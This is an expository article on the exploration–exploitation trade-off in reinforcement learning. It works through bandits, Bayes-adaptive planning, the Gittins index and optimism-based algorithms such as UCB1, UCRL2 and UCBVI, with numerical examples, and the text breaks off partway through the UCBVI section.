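# Exploration and Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning: Managing Uncertainty for Sample Efficiency and Safety

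## The problem: learning and performing at the same time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. An agent may be a program that plays a game, the controller of a robot, or a system that picks treatments for patients. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to increase its total score over the long run. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) explain that this differs from other kinds of machine learning because the agent learns only from data its own actions produce, with none prepared in advance. An agent that has visited a small part of its environment therefore knows only that part.

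An agent that learns while it performs faces a conflict between exploration and exploitation. It exploits when it takes the action that looks best on current evidence, and explores when it takes a worse-looking action for what it may learn. The agent must divide a single sequence of actions between the two. How much it should explore depends on how much it still does not know, and about what, which is why estimates of uncertainty are central to the subject.

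### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a robot. An action is something the agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. The reward is the score for that step. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action.

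A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. If the horizon is finite, the agent's return is the sum of its rewards. For a task that never ends, the return usually weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1, so that the sum stays finite. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest value. Exploration matters because the agent does not know the transition probabilities and rewards. If it knew them all, it could work out the best policy without taking any steps.

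Reinforcement learning agents are broadly either model-based or model-free. A model-based agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, then plans with this estimated model. A model-free agent estimates values, or adjusts its policy, directly from experience. Both have to explore, but a model-based agent is uncertain about how the environment works, while a model-free agent is uncertain about how good its actions are.

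The simplest case is a bandit, an MDP with only one state, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each round, the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. Pulling an arm doesn't change the situation the agent faces next, so the agent only has to learn each arm's average reward. An example with two arms is enough to show most of the difficulties of learning and performing at the same time. Suppose each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Arm A gives 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6, but the agent doesn't know these probabilities.

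### Two ways of keeping score

Regret is the reward lost during learning, compared with always following the best policy. In the example, every pull of A adds 0.1 to expected regret and every pull of B adds nothing, so 300 pulls of A add 30, whenever they happen. How fast regret grows matters more than its total. Linear regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round never shrinks. Sublinear regret grows more slowly, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

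Sample complexity is the number of interactions an agent needs to find a policy within a stated distance of the best, usually with a stated probability of success. It does not count the reward the agent loses while learning.

Which score is right depends on who bears the losses from the experiments. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial on severely ill patients with the testing of a skin cream. The patients in the trial are the people the doctors are trying to cure, so every wrong assignment counts and regret is the proper measure. The cosmetics firm tests first and sells later, so its losses during testing don't matter as long as it ends up selling a good cream. The choice of score can also change what the task is. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) considers a learner that can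 choose the situations in which it experiments, and points out that regret makes this choice trivial. The learner can score well by choosing the same situation every time and finding one good action there, while learning little about the others.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that, in the long run, an agent cannot do best on both measures. They studied simple regret, which is the shortfall of the one arm the learner recommends when its rounds run out. Unlike sample complexity, simple regret fixes the number of rounds and measures the quality of the recommendation. For three or more arms, the smaller the regret a method guarantees during learning, the larger its simple regret must be on some ordering of the arms. This is because a method with very low regret pulls an inferior arm only about ln n times in n rounds, and so gathers little evidence about it. Its simple regret can then fall only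 as a power of n, whereas pulling all arms equally often makes simple regret fall exponentially. The result applies when n is large. At small and moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues found that low-regret methods can give the better final recommendation as well.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, found a sharper conflict between sublinear regret and the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, a close relative of sample complexity. A PAC guarantee limits, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best by more than a chosen amount. If that amount is small enough, no algorithm can offer both a finite limit of this kind and sublinear expected regret on every two-armed bandit. To apply their argument to the example, suppose the agent gives up on arm A after some finite number of pulls, which is sensible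 when A's average reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.6. If A's average reward were 0.7, the agent could, with some probability, see the same disappointing early results, give up on A, and lose an average of 0.1 a round forever. To keep expected regret sublinear, the agent must keep returning to every arm, at increasingly long intervals.

Neither score measures harm well. Regret is a sum, so a few disasters can produce the same total as many small lapses. Dann and colleagues observe that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

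### What more data can and cannot remove

Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Even a perfect model of a fair coin gives only a 50% chance of heads, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also put 50% on each answer when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it.

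The distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and randomness in the outcomes may make no difference to an agent that makes one decision and stops. It matters once the agent can act in order to learn. Suppose the agent has pulled an arm a million times and received a payoff on half of the pulls. The next result is as unpredictable as a yes-or-no result can be, but another pull would teach the agent almost nothing that could change a later choice. If the agent has pulled an arm only once, a few more results could change how it ranks the arms. Only epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to explore, and an agent that mistakes randomness for it will keep testing arms just because their payoffs are random.

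The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the agent can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once the learner has a second, so what looked like randomness was missing information. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the more general point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. But the boundary is firm enough to work with if the agent's sensors and its description of the state are fixed.

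To use its epistemic uncertainty, the agent has to represent it, and one way is with probabilities. The prior is a probability distribution over possible environments before the agent sees any data, and the posterior is the distribution after it has seen the data. Suppose the agent starts out treating every payoff rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then pulls arm B once and gets nothing. Its average for B is now 0, but under its posterior the expected rate is 1/3, and there is still a 25% chance that the rate is above 0.5.

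The other way is to keep a set of plausible models, meaning all those consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level. For an arm that pays 0 or 1, by a standard inequality, the true rate is within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the observed average with at least 95% probability, for any number of pulls n fixed in advance. At n = 1 this margin is 1.36, which is wider than the range of possible rates, so the first pull rules out nothing. At n = 100 it is 0.14. If the observed averages are close to the true rates, the intervals for A and B stop overlapping only at around 740 pulls of each.

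Either representation helps only if the agent's uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it matches the errors the agent actually makes. This match can be defined in more than one way.

### How an agent gets stuck

Suppose an agent pulls each arm once and then always pulls whichever arm has the better average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, arm A pays on its first pull and arm B does not. B's average is then 0, while A's drifts down towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, because it includes one success. So the agent never pulls B again, and it loses 0.1 a round on average.

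More data does not help, because all of the new data come from arm A. The agent's estimate of A becomes excellent, but its faulty estimate of B is never corrected. The chance of such an outcome is at least 0.2. Both arms can also fail on the first pull, again with probability 0.2, and the agent then sticks permanently with the first arm to give a reward. If the agent breaks ties at random, that arm is A about 45% of the time.

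*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a nearly complete account of when an agent that only exploits can fall into this trap. It defines a "decoy" as a possible world in which some inferior arm has the same payoff as in the real world, but is the best arm. In this example, a world where A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.2 is a decoy, and the agent can't distinguish it from the real world however many times it pulls A. For problems with finitely many possible worlds, the paper proves that a purely exploiting agent can get stuck permanently if a decoy exists, and achieves sublinear regret if none does. If the agent knew beforehand that the two rates add up to 1.1, for instance, it could infer from A's rate of 0.5 that B pays 0.6, and it would not get stuck. But problems without decoys are easy for any reasonable method, so this result is a weak defence of exploiting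 alone.

One reason to avoid exploration is that it burdens present users for the benefit of later ones. Another is that it makes a system harder to build. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge both, and note that large experiments have had mixed results, with some finding that pure exploitation does well. Their theory partly explains these results. Exploitation alone can succeed when the agent faces sufficiently varied situations and the reward has a simple linear form. Even where it fails, the probability of getting stuck may be very small. However, in most of the bandit problems they examined without such variety, it fails on almost every instance.

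The oldest remedy is to add some randomness. An epsilon-greedy agent takes a random action with a fixed probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the agent pulls B in at least one round out of twenty on average, so its estimates eventually become accurate and it doesn't stay stuck on A. But half of its random actions still land on A, which loses an average of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per round. Over 10,000 rounds that adds up to about 50, compared with about 1,000 for the agent stuck on A. The regret is still linear, because the agent keeps experimenting at the same rate even after a million rounds, when the evidence leaves no doubt that B is better.

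At the beginning, the same rate is too low, because collecting 740 pulls of an arm that currently looks worse takes nearly 15,000 rounds. Lowering ε over time reduces the waste at the end, but it still spreads experiments evenly over arms that might be the best and arms that plainly are not. A good rule explores in proportion to what is still unknown. The gain is large because the best achievable regret in a bandit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and going from ten thousand rounds to a million multiplies that logarithm by just 1.5.

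### Trials and controllers

The problem is older than machine learning. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) asked how to choose between two treatments when few results are available. He saw no objection to using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action required before more can be collected". He proposed giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to the probability, on the evidence so far, that it is the better one. In the unlucky start described above, with one success for A and one failure for B, that probability is 1/6 for B if all success rates are equally likely beforehand. Thompson's rule would therefore give B to one patient in six, while the purely exploiting agent would give it to none.

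Two years later he tested the rule by hand. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) describes a machine made from the lid of a cardboard box and some ball bearings, which he shuffled to draw each assignment with the right probability. One imaginary treatment failed three times in four, and the other failed half the time. In two runs of 100 trials each, the machine picked the worse treatment 23 times in the first and 14 times in the second.

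Control engineers encountered the same problem. A controller for a machine with unknown characteristics has to use the same commands to steer the machine and to learn how it responds. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this "dual control" in a series of papers that ipu.ru's *Alexander A. Feldbaum* dates from 1960. He showed that an optimal solution exists in principle, by planning over everything the controller might learn, though the computation is usually infeasible.

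Feldbaum's theory included two responses to uncertainty, probing and caution. The driver of an unfamiliar car probes by testing the brakes early on an empty road, and is cautious in leaving extra distance in traffic until it's clear how strong the brakes are. Random exploration does neither. Besides being slow, as Amin and colleagues note, it can lead a robot to repeat unsafe actions, because the rule doesn't distinguish harmless experiments from dangerous ones.

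An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can direct exploration towards actions that are uncertain and may turn out well, and restrain it from actions that are uncertain and may do harm. Often both apply to the same action, since one that a robot has never tried may be its best option or may damage it.

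## Planning over beliefs: the exact solution and its cost

The modern version of Feldbaum's optimal controller makes the agent's belief part of the state. Two drivers may be at the same spot and speed, but if only one has tested the brakes, the best action for one may be wrong for the other. Once the state includes the belief, testing the brakes moves the agent to a state with a higher value. The agent can weigh that action against the alternatives, so it needs no separate rule for when to explore.

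### The belief as part of the state

Researchers call the enlarged task a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Each of its states pairs the physical state s with the belief b, the agent's posterior. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) builds it for an agent that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. The belief is then a table of counts. For each state s, action a and next state s′, the table holds the number of times a has led from s to s′, plus a starting number that expresses the prior. The agent estimates the probability of s′ by dividing this count by the total for s and a.

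Suppose the agent takes action a and arrives in s′. Its physical state is now s′, and one count in the table goes up by one. Chance decides only where the agent lands, and Bayes' rule then fixes the new belief, b′. So the agent can work out the probability of every move from one pair to another using nothing but its own belief, even though it doesn't know the environment. The enlarged task is an ordinary MDP with no unknown parts, and the standard planning equation, named after Richard Bellman, applies to it. With H steps left, the best achievable value is

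V_H(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × V_{H−1}(s′, b′) ],

where R(s, a) is the reward and the sum runs over the possible next states. An agent that ignored learning would have b on the right-hand side in place of b′. That one change supplies the whole incentive to explore, because an action that improves the belief leads to a pair with a higher value. A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other policy has a higher expected return when the prior supplies the weights for the possible environments.

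### What one more try is worth

For example, a bandit might have one arm that always gives a reward of 0.55 and another that gives 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent initially treats all values of this probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its belief about the second arm is a pair of counts, which starts at (1, 1) and becomes (2, 1) after a success or (1, 2) after a failure. The expected probability of success is the first count divided by the total.

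With one round left, the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent should take the certain 0.55. With two rounds left, taking the certain reward twice yields 1.10. If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it expects 0.5 in the first round. After a success, the arm's expected reward rises to 2/3 and the agent stays with it. After a failure, the agent switches to the certain arm. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108. Trying the unknown arm first gives up 0.05 in the first round and gains 0.058 on average in the second, so the net value of the information is 0.008.

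With three rounds left, the same calculation gives 1.725 for trying the unknown arm first and 1.65 for taking three certain payments. The gain of 0.075 is nine times the gain with two rounds left. Over a very long run, the gain approaches 0.10 a round, because an agent that knew the unknown arm's rate and always took the better arm would average 0.651 a round, compared with 0.55 from the certain arm.

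### The Gittins index

Solving the planning equation exactly is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. After 100 pulls, two arms with unknown rates can have about 177,000 different combinations of counts, and ten such arms can have about 5 × 10²¹. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives a formula for the amount of computation required, which comes to about 1.1 billion evaluations for three treatments and 100 patients.

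John Gittins and D. M. Jones published a usable solution to the bandit problem in 1974, after statisticians had long doubted that one existed. Gittins's 1979 paper included a brief table of the numbers it requires. The agent computes one number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, from that arm's own counts, and pulls the arm with the highest index. In the example with three treatments, this reduces the number of evaluations from 1.1 billion to 4,851, and the lower number stays the same however many arms there are.

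An arm's index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted pulls that any stopping rule can achieve. It is also the certain payment per round that the agent would value exactly as much as the arm. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) treat this second interpretation as central to the method, which compares each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and all rates equally likely beforehand, Villar and colleagues compute an index of 0.87 for an untried arm. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore choose the untried arm over one that pays 0.86 every round, even though the untried arm's expected rate is only 0.5.

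Looking only one step ahead can give different answers. Scully and Terenin imagine an agent that already holds a prize of 10 and can open either or both of two boxes, paying 1 for each and keeping only the best prize. The first box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the second holds 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected net gain of 1 against 0.6 for the second. But the second box has the higher index, 13 against 12, and the agent does better to open it first because it can still open the first box if the second is empty. This plan has an expected value of 11.4 after costs, against 11.3 for starting with the first box.

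Gittins's theorem assumes that the arms are independent and change only when pulled, that the horizon is infinite, and that the discount factor is constant. If the agent knows that two arms' payoff rates add up to 1.1, pulling one arm changes its belief about the other, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't apply when the horizon is finite. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a two-round counterexample, in which an index adapted to the remaining time picks the less uncertain arm once its expected payoff is 0.08 higher, while the exact solution requires a difference of 0.12. The loss from using the index seems small, at least for two arms and short horizons, where the two rules behaved almost identically in simulations.

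A general MDP has no separate arms. Walking down one corridor changes which rooms an agent can reach next, so the agent cannot value each room on its own. Brute force is also infeasible. Even with 10 states and 2 actions, the belief table holds 200 counts. If each of the 2 actions can lead to 5 next states, an agent that looks 20 steps ahead must consider 10²⁰ possible histories.

### Searching forward from the current belief

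An agent that must act now needs values only for the beliefs it may soon reach. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) applies this idea in an algorithm called Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Before each real action, BAMCP repeatedly draws an environment from the posterior and simulates an episode in it, up to thousands of times. The simulated episodes form a tree of possible histories. At each branching point, the algorithm chooses the action with the highest average return so far plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. When time runs out, the agent takes the action at the root of the tree with the highest average return.

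Recomputing the posterior at every simulated step would be slow. BAMCP doesn't need to do this inside the tree, because the samples that reach each branch already follow the correct posterior. In the example with the unknown arm, BAMCP draws success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. Higher rates produce more successes, so the average rate among simulations that take the "success" branch is 2/3, the posterior mean given by Bayes' rule. BAMCP also samples only the parts of an environment that a simulation visits, which made it 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states.

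Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP's values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. In the maze, with up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP collected a total reward of 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier method. Convergence can be slow when two actions are nearly equal in value. In one of their tests, the unknown arm had an index of 0.504 and the other arm gave a certain reward of 0.5, and BAMCP needed a very large number of simulations to tell them apart reliably.

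### Learning the policy in advance

Another approach does the planning computation during training instead of when the agent acts. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent on many tasks from one family, such as grids with the goal in different places. A neural network takes the agent's history in the current task and outputs a belief about the task, represented by the mean and spread of a short vector. The network learns to form this belief by training with a second network that uses it to predict past and future states and rewards. The policy receives both the physical state and the belief, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise return over the whole period of learning. In a new task, the agent acts without planning or changing its weights.

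On a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, a Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, matches an agent that knows where the goal is. VariBAD did so from the third episode. Posterior sampling, a substitute that takes less computation, draws one environment from the posterior and acts as if it were true. It needed six episodes because it walks to one guessed cell after another and repeatedly crosses the same ground. In simulated robot locomotion, VariBAD's first-episode performance nearly matched that of a policy given the task, though in two of the four environments the agent only had to work out whether to run forwards or backwards.

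Zintgraf and colleagues' method lacks the formal guarantees that some planning methods have. They also expect it to perform poorly on tasks outside the training family, where the network's inferences will be wrong and the policy will receive beliefs it was not trained on.

### Giving up before finding the best policy

Kolter and Ng proposed an approximation that requires much less computation. Their agent plans with its average estimate of the transition probabilities and holds the belief fixed while it plans. To make up for the missing value of information, it adds to each reward an exploration bonus that grows with epistemic uncertainty. The bonus is β/(1 + n), where n is the agent's count for that state and action, including the starting count from the prior. With β = 2H², they proved that the agent is within ε of Bayes-optimal on all but roughly |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, where |S| and |A| are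 the numbers of states and actions. This bonus is much too large in practice. On a five-state chain with H = 6, the formula gives β = 72, but β = 2.5 worked better.

They also found that such an agent may never discover the best policy. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and a second always gives a known reward slightly below 3/4. For any fixed bonus formula that shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is a version of this problem in which the agent has a probability above 0.15 of eventually choosing the second arm forever. The average of n results typically misses the true rate by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to make up for an unlucky run. Once the agent switches to the known arm, it never switches back, like the agent that only exploits.

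The proof covers bonuses, and Kolter and Ng extend its conclusion to Bayes-optimal agents by arguing more generally that extra exploration has no benefit if it cannot increase reward within the horizon. An example using the Gittins index confirms this. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can choose between a certain reward of 0.55 and an untried arm whose true success rate is 0.6. In the table that Villar and colleagues print, the untried arm's index falls from 0.87 to 0.70, 0.57 and 0.47 over three straight failures. Since 0.47 is below 0.55, the agent never tries the arm again. This happens with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, and from then on the agent loses an average of 0.05 a round.

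The Bayes-optimal agent abandons the arm even though its posterior still gives a 4% chance that the arm is better. It does so because the expected discounted benefit of another try is now smaller than the reward it expects to lose by trying. A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal on average over the prior, so it can still have linear regret in some environments.

Stopping early also lowers a clinical trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. Villar and colleagues found in simulations that bandit rules put more patients on the better treatment but left the trial with low power. They suggested assigning a fixed share of patients to the control treatment and using the bandit rule for the others.

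### Letting uncertainty set the weight of the reward

Ma and Lee (2026), in *EUBRL*, keep Kolter and Ng's cheap planning with a fixed belief, but they aim at the best policy for the true environment. They object to simply adding a bonus to the estimated reward, because when the agent has little data the estimate itself is unreliable, and the error spreads through the whole plan. In EUBRL the agent plans with

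(1 − u) × estimated reward + u × epistemic uncertainty,

where u is the epistemic uncertainty about that state and action as a fraction of its maximum. Early on, u is near 1 and the agent mostly ignores its reward estimates and seeks out what it does not know. As data accumulate, u falls and the estimated reward takes over. The uncertainty term combines doubt about transitions with doubt about rewards, and a scaling factor sets its size.

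Ma and Lee proved bounds on regret and sample complexity that, for a suitable scaling factor and a broad class of priors, are close to the best any algorithm can guarantee. Their basic regret bound gets this close only after about |S|³|A|/(1 − γ) steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 200,000 steps for 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.99.

The experiments cover problems small enough for the agent to keep a separate count for each state and action. On the five-state chain, EUBRL averaged a return of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,158 for posterior sampling and 3,078 for planning with the average estimates and no bonus. But an older method with a variance-based bonus reached 3,465, a difference within the margin of error. Ma and Lee report a clearer advantage on larger and noisier problems. In a grid where the agent must make a long run of correct moves through random transitions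 to reach the main reward, a version of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task in every run. They leave extending the method to neural networks as an open problem.

### Dependence on the prior

All of these methods start from a prior, and a confident prior can prevent the exploration that would correct it. Suppose the agent in the two-armed example starts with counts of (10, 10) instead of (1, 1). Its expected rate for the unknown arm is still 0.5, but two successes in a row would raise it only to 12/22, or 0.545. With three or fewer rounds left, no result could change the agent's choice, so the information has no value and the agent never tries the arm.

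Good priors improve performance. Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on an infinite grid in which rows and columns differed in how often they held rewards. The agent collected more reward with the correct prior than with one that swapped the settings for rows and columns. For VariBAD, the family of training tasks serves as the prior.

Ma and Lee proved that EUBRL can fail too. With the scaling factor set to 1 and a strong but incorrect prior about a two-armed bandit, it can keep choosing the worse arm indefinitely. The prior's strength matters as much as its content. In Kolter and Ng's tests on the chain, very weak priors did little harm, while a strong uniform prior misdescribed the environment and shrank the bonus that would have led the agent to check it.

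## Optimism: adding a bonus for what is unknown

An optimistic agent works out a range of plausible values for each action and acts as if the highest were the true one. Unlike planning over beliefs, this method needs no prior. It isn't optimal on average over a prior, but its guarantees hold in every environment of a given kind.

### Deriving the bonus

The best-known optimistic rule for bandits is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) derives it from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an arm's true mean is μ, then by the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the average of n rewards from that arm falls below μ by c or more with probability at most exp(−2nc²). The same bound applies to the probability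 that the average exceeds μ by c or more.

The agent needs a margin c that makes such errors rare. In round t, UCB1 uses c = √(2 ln t / n), which lowers the probability of an error to exp(−4 ln t), or t⁻⁴. The probability has to be this small because n depends on the agent's earlier results, so the proof has to cover every possible pair of counts for an inferior arm and the best arm. There are up to t² pairs, each with an error probability of 2t⁻⁴, so the total for round t is at most 2/t². Summed over all rounds, this is at most π²/3, so misleading intervals cause at most about 3.3 extra pulls of an inferior arm on average, however long the agent runs.

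UCB1 pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest score, where

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n).

Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 10. At t = 110 the bonuses are 0.31 and 0.97, so the scores are 0.91 and 1.47, and the agent tries B. B's score exceeds the maximum reward of 1 because ten pulls give only a rough estimate of its average at this confidence level. If B's average stays at 0.5, the agent pulls it 48 more times before A's score is higher. The agent still returns to B occasionally, because ln t keeps growing and slowly raises the bonus of any arm the agent isn't pulling.

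### Why acting on the best case works

Suppose every arm's true mean lies in its interval, within one margin of its average. The best arm's score is then at least its true mean, μ\*. The agent pulls the arm with the highest score, so that arm's score is also at least μ\*. If the arm's true mean equals its score, the agent loses nothing by pulling it. Otherwise, the expected loss is at most 2√(2 ln t / n), the full width of the interval, because the score is one margin above the average and the true mean is at most one margin below it. The pull also increases n, which narrows the interval and lowers the limit on the loss from pulling that arm again.

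An agent that only exploits can underestimate a good arm and never pull it again. Optimism protects against this because an optimistic agent mostly errs by overestimating arms, which leads it to pull them and correct its estimates.

Regret is the total reward lost by pulling inferior arms instead of the best one. Let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean and an inferior arm's. Once the agent has pulled the inferior arm 8 ln T / Δ² times in a run of T rounds, that arm's confidence interval is no wider than Δ, and the agent will pull it again only if a confidence interval fails to contain the true mean. Each pull loses Δ on average, so the arm adds about 8 ln T / Δ to regret. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected regret is at most the sum of these amounts over the inferior arms, plus (1 + π²/3) times the sum of the gaps.

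In the earlier example, where the arms give a reward with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the limit is about 737 after 10,000 rounds and 1,106 after a million. An agent stuck on the worse arm loses 1,000 over 10,000 rounds and 100,000 over a million.

The formula gives a very large bound when Δ is tiny, even though an arm that is barely worse than the best can add only a little regret. Adding up the interval widths directly avoids this problem. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n, an arm that the agent pulls n times adds at most 4√(2n ln T) to the regret, as long as the intervals contain the true means. With K arms sharing T rounds, the total regret is at most 4√(2KT ln T), whatever the gaps. The proofs for MDPs use this second calculation.

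### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic regret is the best an agent can achieve. For any inferior arm j, and for large T,

E[N_j(T)] ≥ ln T / KL(p_j, p\*).

N_j(T) is the number of times the agent pulls arm j in T rounds, and E[…] is the average over repeated runs. p_j and p\* are the reward distributions of arm j and the best arm. KL(p_j, p\*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p_j / p\*) over rewards from arm j. It measures how much evidence one pull of arm j gives that its rewards do not come from p\*, and it is close to zero when the two distributions are nearly alike.

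The bound applies to policies whose regret grows slowly in every bandit of the family under study. This excludes an agent that always pulls the first arm, because its regret is zero if that arm is the best but grows linearly otherwise.

A rough argument explains the formula. Over m pulls, an arm as good as the best one would produce results typical of arm j with probability about exp(−m × KL). An agent that wrongly gave up on a slightly better arm would lose reward in every remaining round, of which there may be nearly T. It must therefore reduce the probability of this mistake to about 1/T, which takes m = ln T / KL pulls.

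For payoff rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204, so the agent must pull the worse arm about 49 ln T times, or roughly 680 times in a million rounds. UCB1's guarantee allows about 800 ln T pulls, or 11,000. UCB2, a more complicated version by Auer and colleagues, pulls arms in blocks of growing length. Its guarantee can be brought as close as desired to 50 ln T, but it includes an extra constant that grows without limit as the guarantee approaches that figure.

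They also tested UCB1-Tuned, a version whose bonus depends on how much an arm's rewards have varied and is at least 2.8 times smaller than UCB1's. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of their experiments, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. They compared it mainly with an epsilon-greedy agent that lowers ε in proportion to 1/t. This agent usually performed best when its settings were tuned to each problem, but its performance dropped quickly when the tuning was wrong. To guarantee logarithmic regret, it also needs a known lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms.

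### Optimism about where actions lead

In an MDP, the agent can be optimistic about both rewards and the states its actions lead to. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, and updates it with what the agent observes. The agent always follows the best policy for its current model. If the policy earns much less than the model predicts, the agent must have reached a part of the environment that the model gets wrong, and it learns from the visit.

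Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that R-MAX reaches near-optimal average reward in polynomial time, so the time required does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Kearns and Singh had proved a similar result for E³, a more complex algorithm, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Jaksch, Ortner and Auer report in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that both guarantees translate into regret that grows as T^(2/3) at best. They reduced the exponent to 1/2.

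The UCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of plausible models. A model is plausible if, for every state and action, its mean reward and transition probabilities are each within a certain margin of the observed averages. Both margins shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The margin for the transition probabilities also contains a factor of √|S|, where |S| is the number of states, because the agent must estimate a probability for each possible next state.

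UCRL2 then searches for the policy and plausible model that together give the highest average reward. It uses a modified form of value iteration, the standard method of computing values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. For each action, the modified version shifts as much probability as the margin allows to the most valuable next state and takes it from the least valuable ones. Suppose an action has led to a valuable room in 20% of tries and the probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by 0.4 in total. Adding 0.2 to the room's probability means removing 0.2 from other states, which uses the full 0.4, so UCRL2 plans as if the chance of reaching the room were 40%. The agent follows the resulting policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, and then plans again.

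With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 × D|S| × √(|A|T ln(T/δ)).

D is the diameter of the MDP, which is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this average is largest. An experiment can leave the agent in a poor part of the environment, and getting back may take up to D steps on average. A finite diameter also means that the agent can recover from every mistake, which is not true of a robot that can break by falling down the stairs.

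Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm, and any sufficiently large |S|, |A|, D and T, there is an MDP on which the algorithm's expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(D|S||A|T). Ignoring logarithms and constants, the upper bound is √(D|S|) times this lower bound.

UCRL2 also has logarithmic regret when the best policy's average reward exceeds the second best's by a gap g. The leading term is 34² × D²|S|²|A| ln T / g.

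The constants are very large. For 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound guarantees average regret below 0.1 per step, with 95% confidence, only after about 130 billion steps. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't predict how long training will actually take, and it is too weak to help anyone choose a training budget.

### Carrying the bonus backwards

UCBVI, or upper confidence bound value iteration, is simpler. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for tasks that restart after H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and starts planning from the last step of the episode. For each state s and action a, it computes

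Q(s, a) = reward + average value of the next state + 7HL/√n,

where L is the logarithmic factor ln(5|S||A|T/δ). It caps the result at H, the highest possible return, and never lets an estimate rise from one episode to the next. An action that the agent has never tried gets the full H. The state's value is the highest Q among its actions, and the agent uses this value when it plans the step before.

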